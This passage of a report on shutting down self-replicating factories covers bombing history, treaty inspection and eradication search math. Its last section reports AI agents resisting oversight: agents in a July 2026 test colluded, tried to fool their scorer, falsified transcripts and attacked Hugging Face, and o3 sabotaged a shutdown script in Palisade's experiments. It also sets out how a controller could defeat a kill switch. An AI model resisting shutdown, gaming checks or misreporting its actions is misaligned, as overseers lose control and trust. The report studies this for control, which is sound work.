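Crews can now disable the equipment, dismantle it or destroy it. To disable a machine, they leave it in place but remove or disconnect something it needs, such as its control computer. To dismantle it, they take it apart and move the pieces away. To destroy it, they damage it beyond repair, for example by cutting up its frame. The times in the table are rough judgements for one factory.

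| Method | Time needed | How someone could reverse it | How inspectors can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable | Hours or days | Replace the missing part or reconnect the machine | Fit seals and keep returning to examine them |
| Dismantle | Weeks or months | Recover the pieces and reassemble them | List the pieces and guard the place where they are stored |
| Destroy | Weeks or months on site, minutes by bombing | Make or buy new equipment | Watch the work and match the remains to the inventory |

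Disabling factories first could rescue a campaign that started late. In the earlier example, crews who could dismantle 100 factories a year could never eliminate a population of 200. If they can disable a factory in a tenth of the time, they can disable 1,000 a year. All 200, and the 15 or so built in the meantime, would then be disabled in about eleven weeks. Dismantling them would take another two years, and the plan works only if nobody restarts them during that time.

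Preventing closed factories from restarting takes many inspections. OPCW inspectors may visit each closed chemical weapons plant up to four times a year, and at that rate 215 disabled factories would need 860 visits a year. Once inspectors have confirmed that every item on a plant's inventory is destroyed, they remove their seals and instruments and stop the routine visits. Destroying the equipment therefore takes longer at first than disabling it, but it ends the need to check the site.

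A dismantled factory may amount to a packed seed, like the one for NASA's lunar factory, that could be used to start a new factory. Crews should therefore destroy the scarcest core equipment or store it far from the other parts. A sensible approach is to disable every factory quickly, then destroy the core equipment, and finally dismantle whatever has a safe use elsewhere.

### The ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt

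In 1943 British and American planners wanted to bomb an industry that many others depended on, and they chose ball bearings. The German aircraft industry alone used 2.4 million bearings a month, according to Correll's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010). The Bombing Survey estimated that plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, while Correll puts the share at nearly two-thirds.

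On 17 August 1943, 230 American bombers set out to attack the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt, and 36 were lost. In September the plants made only 35 per cent as many bearings as before the raid. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that the raid cut ball-bearing production by 38 per cent, which is compatible with the September figure if he meant production in the whole country. Stocks would last only six to eight weeks, and firms sent men with knapsacks to collect whatever bearings the plants had finished that day.

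The Americans returned to Schweinfurt on 14 October. By Speer's account they destroyed 67 per cent of the town's production capacity, but they lost 60 of the 291 bombers that had crossed the coast. They stopped sending bombers so far into Germany without fighter escorts, and did not bomb the town again for four months. Maxwell Air Force Base's *‘Black Thursday’* reports that the plants were producing again within six weeks.

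The bombs wrecked buildings, but many of the machine tools under the rubble still worked. Correll notes that fewer than a third of the bombs dropped in August weighed 1,000 pounds, and that the lighter ones had limited effect. The German government appointed an official who could requisition any workers and materials he needed, and he spread production among other sites. Designers replaced ball bearings with other types wherever they could, and manufacturers used up stocks. By the autumn of 1944, output had returned to its level before the raids.

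The Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks measurably affected essential war production. John Kenneth Galbraith, one of its directors, later called such attacks "sadly useless" in Outlook India's *Corporate Power*. Speer thought the Allies had been close to success and failed because they stopped. Correll agrees that further raids would have devastated German industry, but the Germans had dispersed the plants by the time the Americans returned in February 1944.

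The later campaign against synthetic oil gives some support to Speer's view. The largest plant, at Leuna, restarted repeatedly, but bombers kept returning. The Survey traced the plant's first months under attack in 1944.

| Attacks | Production restarted | Highest output reported before the next heavy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | After about 10 days | Partial production |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% of capacity |
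| 7 July | 9 July | 53% |
| 20 July | 23 July | 35% |
| Seven attacks, 28 July to 7 October | 14 October | 28% |

From the first attack to the end of the war, the Leuna plant's output averaged 9 per cent of capacity. This took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, one and a half times the tonnage the Allies dropped on the whole ball-bearing industry. Across all the synthetic oil plants, monthly production fell from more than 300,000 tons to 17,000 by September.

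The same effort might not have stopped ball-bearing production. The Germans could move bearing machines to other towns, but they could not easily break up a huge oil plant complex. The Allies also had many more bombers in 1944. Repeated attacks were not always necessary, since a single raid in August 1944 closed the Opel truck plant at Brandenburg for the rest of the war. But the Survey concluded that no indispensable industry as a whole was permanently put out of action by a single attack.

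Dispersal also made production depend more on the railways, because scattered workshops had to send parts to one another. When the Allies bombed the rail network heavily, weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. The Survey considered this the decisive blow to the German economy. Attackers could similarly disrupt a self-replicating system whose factories each made only some of the parts.

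Germany had means of recovery that a self-replicating system might lack. Much of its industry worked only one shift, so idle machines could replace damaged ones. It also sought bearings from Sweden and put up to 350,000 people to work repairing and relocating oil plants. An isolated system already running day and night would have no spare machines and no foreign supplier. But it could make its own machine tools, and its robots could do the repairs.

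Repairs would also use equipment that could have gone into new factories, so bombing would slow growth even if every factory recovered. But if raids held all 100 factories to Leuna's 9 per cent and growth fell in proportion, the number of factories would still double in about 11 years. Holding them to 9 per cent would take 2,200 raids a year at the rate of the attacks on Leuna, and more as the number of factories grew.

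### Chemical weapons plants

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare the location, history, capacity and equipment of each chemical weapons plant. Article V of the treaty, as reproduced by Lewik, gives the state 90 days to close the plants. The rest of the timetable comes from the OPCW's rules. Time limits of up to a year count from the day the treaty takes effect for that state. Longer limits count from 1997, when the treaty first took effect, although the rules adapt the ten-year schedule for states that join later.

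| Time limit | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 90 days | The state closes its plants |
| 90 to 120 days | Inspectors make their first visit, check the inventory and fit temporary seals |
| 240 days | Inspectors have installed the agreed long-term seals and monitoring equipment |
| 1 year | The state begins destroying the plants |
| 5 years | The state finishes destroying plants for less dangerous chemicals |
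| 10 years | The state finishes destroying plants for the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents |

The long-term seals show whether anyone has restarted production or removed a declared item. The owners cannot predict when inspectors will visit, though they normally get 48 hours' notice. Inspectors have access to every part of the plant and choose which items on the inventory to check. At least 180 days before destruction starts, the state must submit a schedule, a layout, a diagram of the production process and a list of everything it will destroy. Inspectors then watch the destruction.

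The state must destroy all the equipment and buildings that the treaty counts as part of the plant, including standard ones. When the state destroys a plant for the most dangerous chemicals, it must also destroy any other declared plant that supplied the first or filled weapons with its product. This prevents the state from keeping the rest of the production chain and rebuilding only the part it destroyed.

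After seventeen years, inspectors had overseen the destruction of only 43 of the 96 declared plants and the conversion of another 22 to peaceful use. Syria had declared many of the other 31 only after it joined the treaty in 2013. Routine inspections depend on declarations, so they cannot find a plant that a government has kept secret.

To convert a plant, a state must justify the request and explain how it will avoid keeping a standby capability to make weapons. If the treaty's members approve the plan, the state must destroy all specialised equipment and remove any special features from the buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines any building that contains specialised equipment in a production layout as specialised, even if it is underground. The converted plant may not make, process or use the most dangerous chemicals or those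 in the next category.

The original deadline for conversion was six years after the treaty took effect, but a later paragraph also lets states that join late apply. For ten years after the conversion, inspectors may enter at any time, watch any activity and take samples from any area. The state must report each year on what the plant does. After the ten years, the OPCW's Executive Council decides what further checks are necessary.

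This way of policing conversion would work less well for self-replicating factories. A chemical weapons plant has distinctive equipment that its owners can destroy while keeping ordinary pumps and buildings, but in a self-replicating factory, the ordinary equipment may be what reproduces. If crews destroyed the drone moulds but left the machine tools and robot arms, they would stop drone production but leave machines that could rebuild the factory. Crews should approve a conversion only if the remaining equipment cannot rebuild the missing equipment, even with help from other converted plants nearby.

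The treaty's timetable would also be far too slow for self-replicating factories. Chemical weapons plants do not build more of themselves, and their owners need outside suppliers and staff to repair or replace them. If replication continued until the 240-day deadline for seals, 100 factories would become about 158, more than the 144 that crews dismantling 100 a year could eliminate. After ten years there would be more than 100,000. The treaty's methods could still be useful, but crews would have to stop replication within days and do the careful checking afterwards.

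### Attacks on Russian drone factories

Russia's main plant for long-range attack drones is in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone near Yelabuga, more than 1,300 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. It makes the Geran-2, a version of Iran's Shahed-136, which flies to a target and explodes. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a $1.75 billion deal with Iran that authorised production there. The original aim was 6,000 drones a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory*.

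Ukraine has attacked drone plants, component makers and storage sites. It has repeatedly hit Atlant-Aero in Taganrog, which makes drone components, with the latest reported strike on 13 January 2026. Accounts conflict on whether it has hit the main plant, at Yelabuga. bne IntelliNews described the plant as untouched, while Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* describes several strikes, including one that caused large fires and closed two airports. The second account is more specific, though it relies partly on Ukraine's General Staff. Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds air defense towers around drone factory* cites a partisan group's claim that Russia has added defences at the site. If the group is right, Russia evidently takes the threat seriously.

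The available figures suggest that output rose despite the attacks. Euromaidan Press' *Russia can produce up to 2700 Shaheds per month* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence once estimated capacity at 2,700 Geran-2s a month. For 2026, the same agency expected Russia to make about 60,000 long-range strike drones of all types, or 5,000 a month, plus 50,000 decoys. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily* reports that this would be about 40 per cent more long-range drones than in 2025. These figures cannot give an exact growth rate, because they cover different sets of drones, come from one side in the war, and include a plan for 2026 rather than actual output.

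Independent researchers also found that the plant had expanded. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Major Developments at Alabuga SEZ Point to Significant Expansion* reports that the plant had exceeded the Russian government's expectations and had a goal of making 25,000 Shahed-136s a year, but that it does not publish its actual output. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026), published by CSIS, a Washington research centre, compares satellite images from October 2021 and November 2025. It estimates that about 15 per cent of the facilities in the Alabuga special economic zone now probably make drones. Satellite images of the buildings cannot show how many drones are made there.

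One attack may have had a larger effect. Trench Art's *Ukrainian Cruise Missiles Blew Up A Critical Factory* (2026) attributes a fall in drone launches to the destruction of VNIIR-Progress, a component plant. Russia launched more than 8,000 Shaheds in May 2026 and was on course for about 6,000 in June. But it had launched between 6,000 and 7,000 in each of March and April, so the May figure may have been unusually high. Launches depend on weather, targets and stocks as well as production.

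Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals Russia's plans to produce Geran and other attack drones* (2026) reports that Russia uses drones within days of making them, so stocks may matter less than usual. If that is right, a serious loss of components should soon reduce launches, and several months of low launches would be better evidence of such a loss than a single month. An analyst cited in the article concluded from satellite images that Ukraine hit three underground stores for drone warheads and fuel on 1 August. In July he had reported that Russia was building new production halls at Alabuga.

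Less than two weeks after the August strike, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 of the newer jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month. *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026) attributes the change of model to the interceptors that were shooting down slower drones, so the change is little evidence of how the factories recovered from attack. Russia seems to have enlarged and defended the main site rather than moved it.

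Output rose despite Ukraine's attacks up to August 2026, so the attacks did not stop production. They may have slowed its growth, but the evidence cannot establish this because there is no comparable set of factories that Ukraine did not attack.

The Yelabuga plant also relied on outside supplies and workers to grow, which a self-replicating factory would not need. Bermudez and colleagues cite reports that China supported it with components and machine tools, and the new Geran-4 uses Chinese engines, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*. The zone has finished housing for around 20,000 workers. Straight Arrow News' *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran* describes some workers as young as 14 and a nearby college that trains more. An effective embargo on engines or machine tools might therefore limit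 production more than damaging the buildings would. Attackers would not have that option against a system that made both for itself.

### Inspected closure and closure by attack

Inspectors can choose the machines that matter, whereas bombers mostly hit whatever is near the aiming point. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, reports that only 27.2 per cent of the Eighth Air Force's bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their aiming points in October 1943, up from 12.7 per cent in July. The Eighth's commander called its October raid on an aircraft factory at Marienburg the classic example of precision bombing. Reconnaissance photographs showed that 286 of the 598 high-explosive bombs dropped there landed inside the factory area and at least 35 hit buildings directly. Modern weapons are far more accurate, but an attacker must still know which machine to hit and where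 it is.

Inspectors can also see the result. After the first Schweinfurt raid, the Eighth Air Force had little idea how much production the Germans had lost, so it could not tell how soon to return. Damage can also help an owner hide equipment, as when Iraq falsely blamed the Gulf War for the loss of its missile-engine machines.

In practice, inspection and attack differ most in how they deal with repairs. Chemical weapons inspectors forbid the replacement of process equipment and come back to check. An attacker can destroy repairs only by attacking again, as at Leuna, and the owner has a strong reason to move the surviving machines somewhere less obvious. If the machines can replicate themselves, each move could create another factory that is not on the crews' list.

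Inspection, however, requires access. The OPCW's head can ask a state to do more to inactivate a plant, but the state may refuse and enter consultations instead. If the owners of a self-replicating system refused to admit inspectors, an attack might be the only quick way to slow its growth. The attackers should aim at equipment that is slow to replace and hard to disperse, such as a chip line, and keep attacking until crews can get inside. Without crews inside, the attackers would have to watch for repairs and new factories indefinitely.

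## Deal with the machines already built and check that nothing restarts

When crews have closed all 100 factories in the invented system, about 83,800 drones remain. Their number will fall if nothing replaces them, but a single overlooked factory could restart growth, so the crews must deal with the drones and keep looking for surviving factories. The machine figures in this section are calculations, and the evidence about searching comes from campaigns against feral animals and smallpox.

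### How long the drones last

With an average life of two years and no new production, the number of drones left after t years is

M(t) = 83,800 e^(−0.5t)

It halves about every 17 months. It falls below 1,000 after 8.9 years and reaches one after nearly 23.

The formula assumes that an old drone is no more likely to fail than a new one, which is reasonable for drones lost in accidents or combat. If every drone instead wore out at exactly two years old, the last would stop flying two years after the factories closed. Real drones probably fall between these cases, though one left unused in a warehouse could outlast both estimates.

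Spare parts slow the decline. Suppose one new part can repair a failed drone. The full fleet has about 41,900 failures a year, so a warehouse holding 41,900 parts would postpone the decline by one year. A fleet of 1,000 has only 500 failures a year, so the same warehouse could keep it flying for more than 80 years. Crews should therefore seize spare parts early, even if there are too few to matter to the full fleet.

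Owners can also use parts from failed drones to make working ones. If two failed drones supply enough good parts for one working drone, the fleet shrinks at only 0.25 a year and takes 17.7 years to fall below 1,000. If it takes four failed drones to make one, the fleet takes 11.8 years. Salvage works best when drones fail for different reasons. If they all fail because their batteries have worn out, they can't supply good batteries.

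### Recall, disable or wait

Crews can shorten the wait by recalling or disabling drones, but they have to reach nearly all of them to make a large difference.

| Share of drones removed at once | Drones left | Years until fewer than 1,000 remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83,800 | 8.9 |
| Half | 41,900 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 8,380 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 4,190 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 838 | 0 |

Removing half the drones saves less than a year and a half, although it also halves the harm they can do in the meantime.

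Waiting for the machines to wear out costs the least and makes sense if they are harmless and cannot build anything, but it is a poor choice if they can rebuild a factory. In the earlier example, a thousand drones could build a factory in a year. If nobody interfered with the fleet, it would do 167,600 drone-years of work before it wore out, enough to build about 168 factories. Even if a military campaign cut the drones' average life to 66 days, they could still build about 15. Crews therefore need to disable such drones at the same time as they close the factories. Drones that cannot build can still be used for parts. At the earlier figure of 400 drones per factory, a fleet of 1,000 could equip two factories.

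Disabling the drones is quickest when they accept a remote order to land and switch off. However, drones that are out of contact will not receive the order, and anyone who regains control of the software can reverse the order. Closing the charging stations would stop most of the drones that did not respond to it.

A recall takes longer, but it leaves the owners nothing to switch back on. It suits machines with known owners who have little reason to hide them, such as farmers with crop-spraying drones. Crews collecting 1,000 drones a day would need 12 weeks for the whole fleet. If the drones are dangerous, the crews should disable them first, then collect them before anyone can reactivate them.

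### What one missed seed costs

If crews miss one working factory and the doubling time is a year, there will be about 1,000 factories after ten years. With a one-month doubling time, reaching that number takes ten months. A packed seed would first need time to set itself up (a year in NASA's lunar plan).

The crews in the example can eliminate at most 144 factories if the doubling time is a year, or 12 if it is a month. A single surviving factory would multiply past those limits in 7.2 years or 3.6 months, respectively, so the crews must find the new factories well before then.

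We can work out how often to search from the removal formula given earlier. It implies that crews who start when the population is at half their limit will finish in exactly one doubling time, which is a reasonable target. Let K be half the limit, D the doubling time, and L the time the crews need to start work after a discovery. One factory grows to K factories in D log₂ K. If the plan allows for two failed searches in a row, three searches must fit into the time available, so the longest safe interval is

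T = (D log₂ K − L) / 3

| Doubling time | Time for one factory to reach half the limit | Search interval if crews can start in two weeks | Search interval if crews need six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.2 years | 2 years | 1.9 years |
| 6 months | 2.6 years | 10 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | 2.6 months | 3 weeks | Too late however often they search |

Disbanding the crews would be a serious mistake if the machines have a one-month doubling time, because even constant searching could not make up for the delay in bringing the crews back. Keeping them on standby makes little difference if growth is slow.

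Survivors also become easier to find as they multiply. The campaign against feral pigs on Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, relied on this. *Kangaroo Island declared feral pig free*, a factsheet from the state's primary industries department (PIRSA), reports that hunters removed 878 pigs, the last three in March 2024. Staff then checked for two years, using more than 350 cameras and testing streams for pig DNA, and found no sign of pigs. ConservationBytes' *World's largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (2026), by a scientist who advised on the checks, describes the official declaration in June 2026.

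According to the factsheet, one breeding pair can become about 100 pigs in two years, which means the population doubles in just over four months. An overlooked pair would probably have become easy to notice before the checks ended. Factories that double every year would need 5.6 years to grow as much. The checking period should therefore depend on the doubling time, and the two years that suit pigs might be too short for slow-growing factories.

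### How to establish that nothing is left

A search that finds nothing makes a survivor less likely but cannot rule one out. Let p be the chance, before any searches, that a factory has survived. Let d be the chance that one search would find it. If n independent searches all find nothing, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a factory is still there:

P = p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p]

The chance that a factory survived, given that every search found nothing, is a fraction. The numerator is the chance that a factory survived and every search missed it. The denominator is the numerator plus the chance that no factory survived. Suppose there is an even chance that a factory survived, and each search finds 80 per cent of survivors. After three empty searches, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.2³, or 0.004, and the denominator is 0.504, so the chance that a factory survived has fallen to about 0.8 per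 cent.

This result fails if some sites are hidden so well that every search misses them. Suppose one survivor in ten is in an underground workshop that the searchers' method can never detect, and each search finds eight-ninths of the others. A single search still finds 80 per cent of all survivors, but repeating it helps much less.

| Empty searches | Chance of a survivor if searches are independent | Chance if one site in ten is undetectable |
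|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9.1% |

However often the crews repeat the search, the chance will never fall below 9.1 per cent. They also cannot tell from the empty searches which column they are in. *Framework for undertaking eradication programs on insular populations of vertebrate pests* (Ramsey and Will, 2012) describes the same problem with trapping. The running total of animals caught levels off both when none are left and when those remaining can no longer be caught by that method. The paper therefore recommends running a separate monitoring method alongside the main one.

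Crews who have searched for factories by their heat could next check purchases of control computers. If this method would reveal half of the sites that heat searches can't detect and at least 80 per cent of the others, one search that finds nothing would cut the chance that a factory remains from 9.2 per cent to about 5 per cent. Repeated heat searches could never lower it that far.

The crews also need a realistic value for d. They could have another team set up test sites, each with a few machine tools and a source of heat, without revealing the locations. If the crews found 20 of 25, d would be about 80 per cent for sites of that kind. It would probably be lower for a site whose owner had worked hard to hide it.

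Ramsey and Will offer two rules for deciding when to stop searching. One is to continue until the chance of wrongly declaring success falls below a chosen limit. The other is to minimise the combined expected cost of stopping too early and searching too long. In the example with independent searches, a fourth search has a 0.6 per cent chance of finding a survivor, but it is still worth doing if missing the factory would cost more than about 160 times as much as a search. With a one-year doubling time it easily might, because a missed factory could lead to a campaign against hundreds. In *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010) used data from a real campaign to estimate how many cats remained towards its end.

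### The feral pigs of Santa Cruz Island

Santa Cruz Island, off California, covers 246 square kilometres. Its owners, the Nature Conservancy and the US National Park Service, hired the New Zealand company Prohunt to remove the island's pigs. *A New Approach for Ungulate Eradication* (Macdonald and Walker, 2008) gives the company's account.

The owners first had 43 kilometres of fence built to divide the island into five zones. From April 2005, Prohunt worked through each zone in the same order, first with traps, then by shooting from a helicopter, then with hunters on foot with dogs. It removed 754 pigs with traps and shot 3,875 from the air. Hunters on foot killed only 261, which took 1,192 hunter-days, or more than four and a half per pig.

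Prohunt chose this sequence because a pig that escapes a hunter is much harder to catch the next time. Helicopter crews often left a group alone if they could not kill all of it. Crews that raid factories should likewise raid connected ones at the same time where they can, so that a raid on one does not warn the others.

Hunters on foot swept each zone twice. They killed 211 pigs in the first sweeps and 47 in the second, which took slightly less effort. If each sweep found the same share of the pigs still present, that share was about 78 per cent, close to the figure in the worked example, and about 13 pigs were left. The estimate leaves out any pigs that neither sweep could have found.

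Prohunt released sterilised pigs with radio collars to find the remaining pigs. These "Judas pigs" sought out other pigs and led the hunters to them. They contributed to 94 kills, including the last pigs in two of the zones. Once they had stopped finding others, Prohunt left them in place as "Sentinels". For most of the monitoring period, at least 70 were on the island, and Prohunt located each one every third day.

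Crews might do something similar with machines by hiding a tracker in a captured drone or a shipment of scarce parts and following it to a hidden site. The parts should be defective so that they do not help the factory.

The Sentinels still missed one uncollared pig, which the hunters on foot had also missed. Macdonald and Walker blame the short hunting season in that zone. Prohunt caught the pig with a net gun. Prohunt also tested an infrared camera, but it could not detect pigs under the dense bushes where they often hid.

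The final checks ran from October 2006 to May 2007. A New Zealand research institute calculated where a pig was most likely to have escaped notice and asked for new searches of 31 to 48 per cent of each zone. Prohunt objected that many of these places were poor pig habitat, so it also searched the best habitat again. Both approaches make sense, because the chance of finding a survivor in a place depends on how likely a pig is to be there and how likely earlier searches were to miss it. Neither these searches nor two helicopter surveys of the whole island found any pigs.

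The *Los Angeles Times* article "Island pig eradication completed" (2007) reports that the campaign killed 5,036 pigs and cost $5 million. It dates the last confirmed death to July 2006, but Macdonald and Walker say Prohunt removed the last collared pig in January 2007, so the newspaper presumably counted only uncollared pigs.

Much of Prohunt's payment depended on clearing the zones, so it had a reason to declare success early. The owners reduced this risk by having the institute decide how much searching was enough, although the institute's analysis used Prohunt's records. A government that pays crews to close factories should also have someone other than the crews confirm the result.

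### Would a machine population meet the criteria for eradication?

Santa Cruz was a favourable case because it was an island and its owners wanted the pigs gone. Bomford and O'Brien's 1990s study *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* gives six criteria for deciding when to attempt eradication. The first three in the table are essential, and the others determine whether eradication is better than continuing control.

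| Criterion | Would a self-replicating system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Removal is faster than growth at every population size | Only if crews can still find factories quickly when few remain |
| Nothing arrives from outside | Probably on the Moon, probably not on Earth |
| Every member that can reproduce is at risk | Not if some are well hidden or in a country that refuses entry |
| Searchers can detect small numbers | Yes for most working factories, no for packed seeds |
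| Eradication is better value than continuing control | Probably, if growth is fast |
| Society and the law support it | Doubtful if people depend on what the factories make |

Removing a population faster than it grows is hardest at the end. On Raoul Island, New Zealand, finding the last feral goat took 1,000 hunter-days, although the island covers less than 30 square kilometres. During the 12-year campaign, the surviving goats learned to avoid hunters, and the recovering vegetation gave them enough food to double their birth rate. Surviving factories might also grow faster if they could take parts from closed factories and broken drones that crews left behind.

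A very small animal population may die out without further hunting because the survivors cannot find mates. Crews cannot count on this with machines, since one complete seed is enough to restart production. Production might still end on its own if the remaining equipment lacked something essential, such as a source of chips.

On Earth, eradication is most likely to fail because of new arrivals from outside. Bomford and O'Brien concluded that Australia could not eradicate feral goats from its mainland, partly because farm goats would keep escaping. California had eradicated the oriental fruit fly 15 times by 1986, which suggests it kept coming back. Ordinary workshops contain many of the machines needed for a new seed, and copies of the software may survive elsewhere. If new seeds can keep appearing, crews will have to keep searching after they have removed every factory.

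If eradication is impossible, the alternative is continuing control. To hold a population that doubles every year at 100 factories, crews would have to remove about 69 a year indefinitely, and the population would double if they stopped for a year. Bomford and O'Brien warn that eradication is often poor value because it costs a great deal at the start, while many of the benefits come decades later. In their hypothetical example, eradication could pay for itself within 30 years if future benefits counted as much as present ones, but not if they were discounted at 10 per cent a year. This objection is weaker for self-replicating factories because they might keep growing for many more doublings than goats, whose damage is limited by food and space.

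### What the end of smallpox certified

The World Health Organization (WHO) had to prove that smallpox was gone from the whole world. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in its history of the campaign, explains that a country had to go at least two years without a human case before WHO would certify it. Independent experts also had to be satisfied that the country's surveillance would have detected any case. In terms of the formula, the experts checked d as well as the number of empty searches.

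The last naturally occurring case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977. WHO certified the Horn of Africa free of the disease exactly two years later, according to *Certification*, another chapter of the history. Smallpox usually takes two or three weeks to pass from one person to the next, so by then a hidden outbreak would have gone through more than 30 rounds of infection without anyone reporting it.

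WHO defined smallpox eradication as the end of illness caused by the virus, though some experts had urged it to require the extinction of the virus as well. Some laboratories kept samples, and in 1978 the virus escaped from one in Birmingham, England, and infected a woman, who died.

A packed seed presents a similar risk. It uses no power, gives off no heat and requires no parts purchases, so years without signs of a factory are little evidence that no seed exists. Inspectors have to look for the equipment itself, using inventories and material balances. Unless they can account for every seed, they should certify only that they found no working factory during a stated period, and should keep searching at the intervals calculated above.

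## Stop production that is run by an AI able to resist

The removal plans so far assume that a factory stays off once crews switch it off. An AI controller might prevent the shutdown, or restart production from a copy of itself on another computer. The evidence about such controllers comes from a 1980 theoretical analysis, policy studies, tests of AI models and a hacking incident in July 2026. None of the AI systems in the tests or the incident ran a factory, so any conclusion about one that does is an inference. The worked examples use invented figures.

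### The unpluggability question

Freitas and Gilbreath report that the NASA team doubted that someone can always pull the plug on a computer, a thought that comforts many people who distrust computers. The team first asked whether designers could give a self-replicating system an internal mechanism that lets outsiders interrupt it, and that the system cannot bypass by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. It then asked how sophisticated a machine must be, at minimum, to discover and bypass a disabling mechanism placed inside it.

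The team reached no firm answer, but concluded that such a machine would need at least four capabilities. Engineers might, for example, hide a relay in a factory's main computer that cuts the power when it receives a radio signal. The table shows how a controller would use each capability to defeat the relay.

| Capability | What the controller would do |
|---|---|
| Concept formation | Work out that a device for stopping it might exist, although nobody has told it so |
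| Self-inspection | Find the relay and trace what it does |
| Automatic programming | Write software that blocks or ignores the signal |
| Physical reconfiguration | Run new wiring round the relay |

The team thought that a machine lacking any one of these probably could not prevent its own deactivation. It did not settle whether all four would be enough. They may not be, because the controller would also need time to finish the work before anybody sent the signal, and a goal that made the work worthwhile.

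A controller that can copy itself may not need the four capabilities. An ordinary computer worm has none of them, yet it survives when any one computer is cleaned because it has already spread to others. The team asked about a mechanism inside one machine, so its question did not cover survival by copying.

Hiding the relay better might not help for long. Designers could leave it out of the description that the factory uses to build copies, but that would not hide it from a machine that needs no description. The team pointed out, when discussing built-in rules of behaviour, that the computer scientist Richard Laing had designed such machines on paper, which reproduce by inspecting their own structure. A factory that can diagnose and replace its own faulty parts could also find the relay by inspecting itself.

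Some qualities that engineers want in a self-replicating factory would also make it harder to stop. Von Tiesenhausen gives each factory's control system the basic duty of keeping the factory fully functional in all foreseeable circumstances, and this duty normally overrides all others. He also wants to insulate the system from any outside influence that is not vital to its work. The NASA team wanted its machines to resist corrupting commands from outside. A controller built this way might treat a genuine order to stop as a fault or an attack, even if nobody had given it a goal of survival.

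### The four capabilities in AI systems of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what investigators for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, learned during six days at OpenAI.

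The trouble usually began with agents whose exercises were impossible because of mistakes in the test. While looking for a way to cheat, they noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software and began using it as a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. One agent became an organiser and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received work that started with it.

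The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their exercises. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had found those answers. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own exercise to gain information for the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join.

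The incident provides evidence about three of the NASA team's four capabilities. The agents showed concept formation when they inferred from a published paper about the exercises that the scorer had a hidden check. OpenAI had not put that check in place, but a controller that searches for an off switch because of a mistaken belief may still find one.

The agents could inspect themselves to a limited extent. They studied the records of their own activity and learned to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained such falsifications, all small. Crews therefore need evidence other than the controller's records. However, inspecting records and software is easier than inspecting the neural network that makes the decisions. Researchers cannot yet tell from a network's billions of numbers exactly why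 it acts as it does, and the incident gives no reason to think that the agents could.

AI systems are strongest at automatic programming. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person an hour or more rose from less than 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent by mid-2025. The agents of July 2026 wrote tools for tampering with their own records, which is close to what a controller would need to do to block a stop signal in software.

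Physical reconfiguration is the weakest of the four capabilities, since an AI in a data centre cannot handle equipment itself. Even in UBTECH's robot factory, people work alongside the machines. But a complete self-replicating system would have this capability, so it would lack the main protection that exists in 2026 against a controller that cannot be unplugged. It is also the system that crews would most need to stop.

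The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, though they say these agents were often unreliable. Some messages were missing from their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A reader of the version on the website LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, still objected to the terms and wanted neutral investigators with the access and independence of American air-crash investigators.

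Activity on the message board wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators do not know why so many ended together. The decline suggests that the company can still stop agents like these while it controls the computers they run on.

### Experiments on interference with shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether AI models would interfere with being shut down. It gave each model a series of simple math problems and access to a computer. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next problem would start a program to shut it down. The model could alter this program. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it in 7 of 100.

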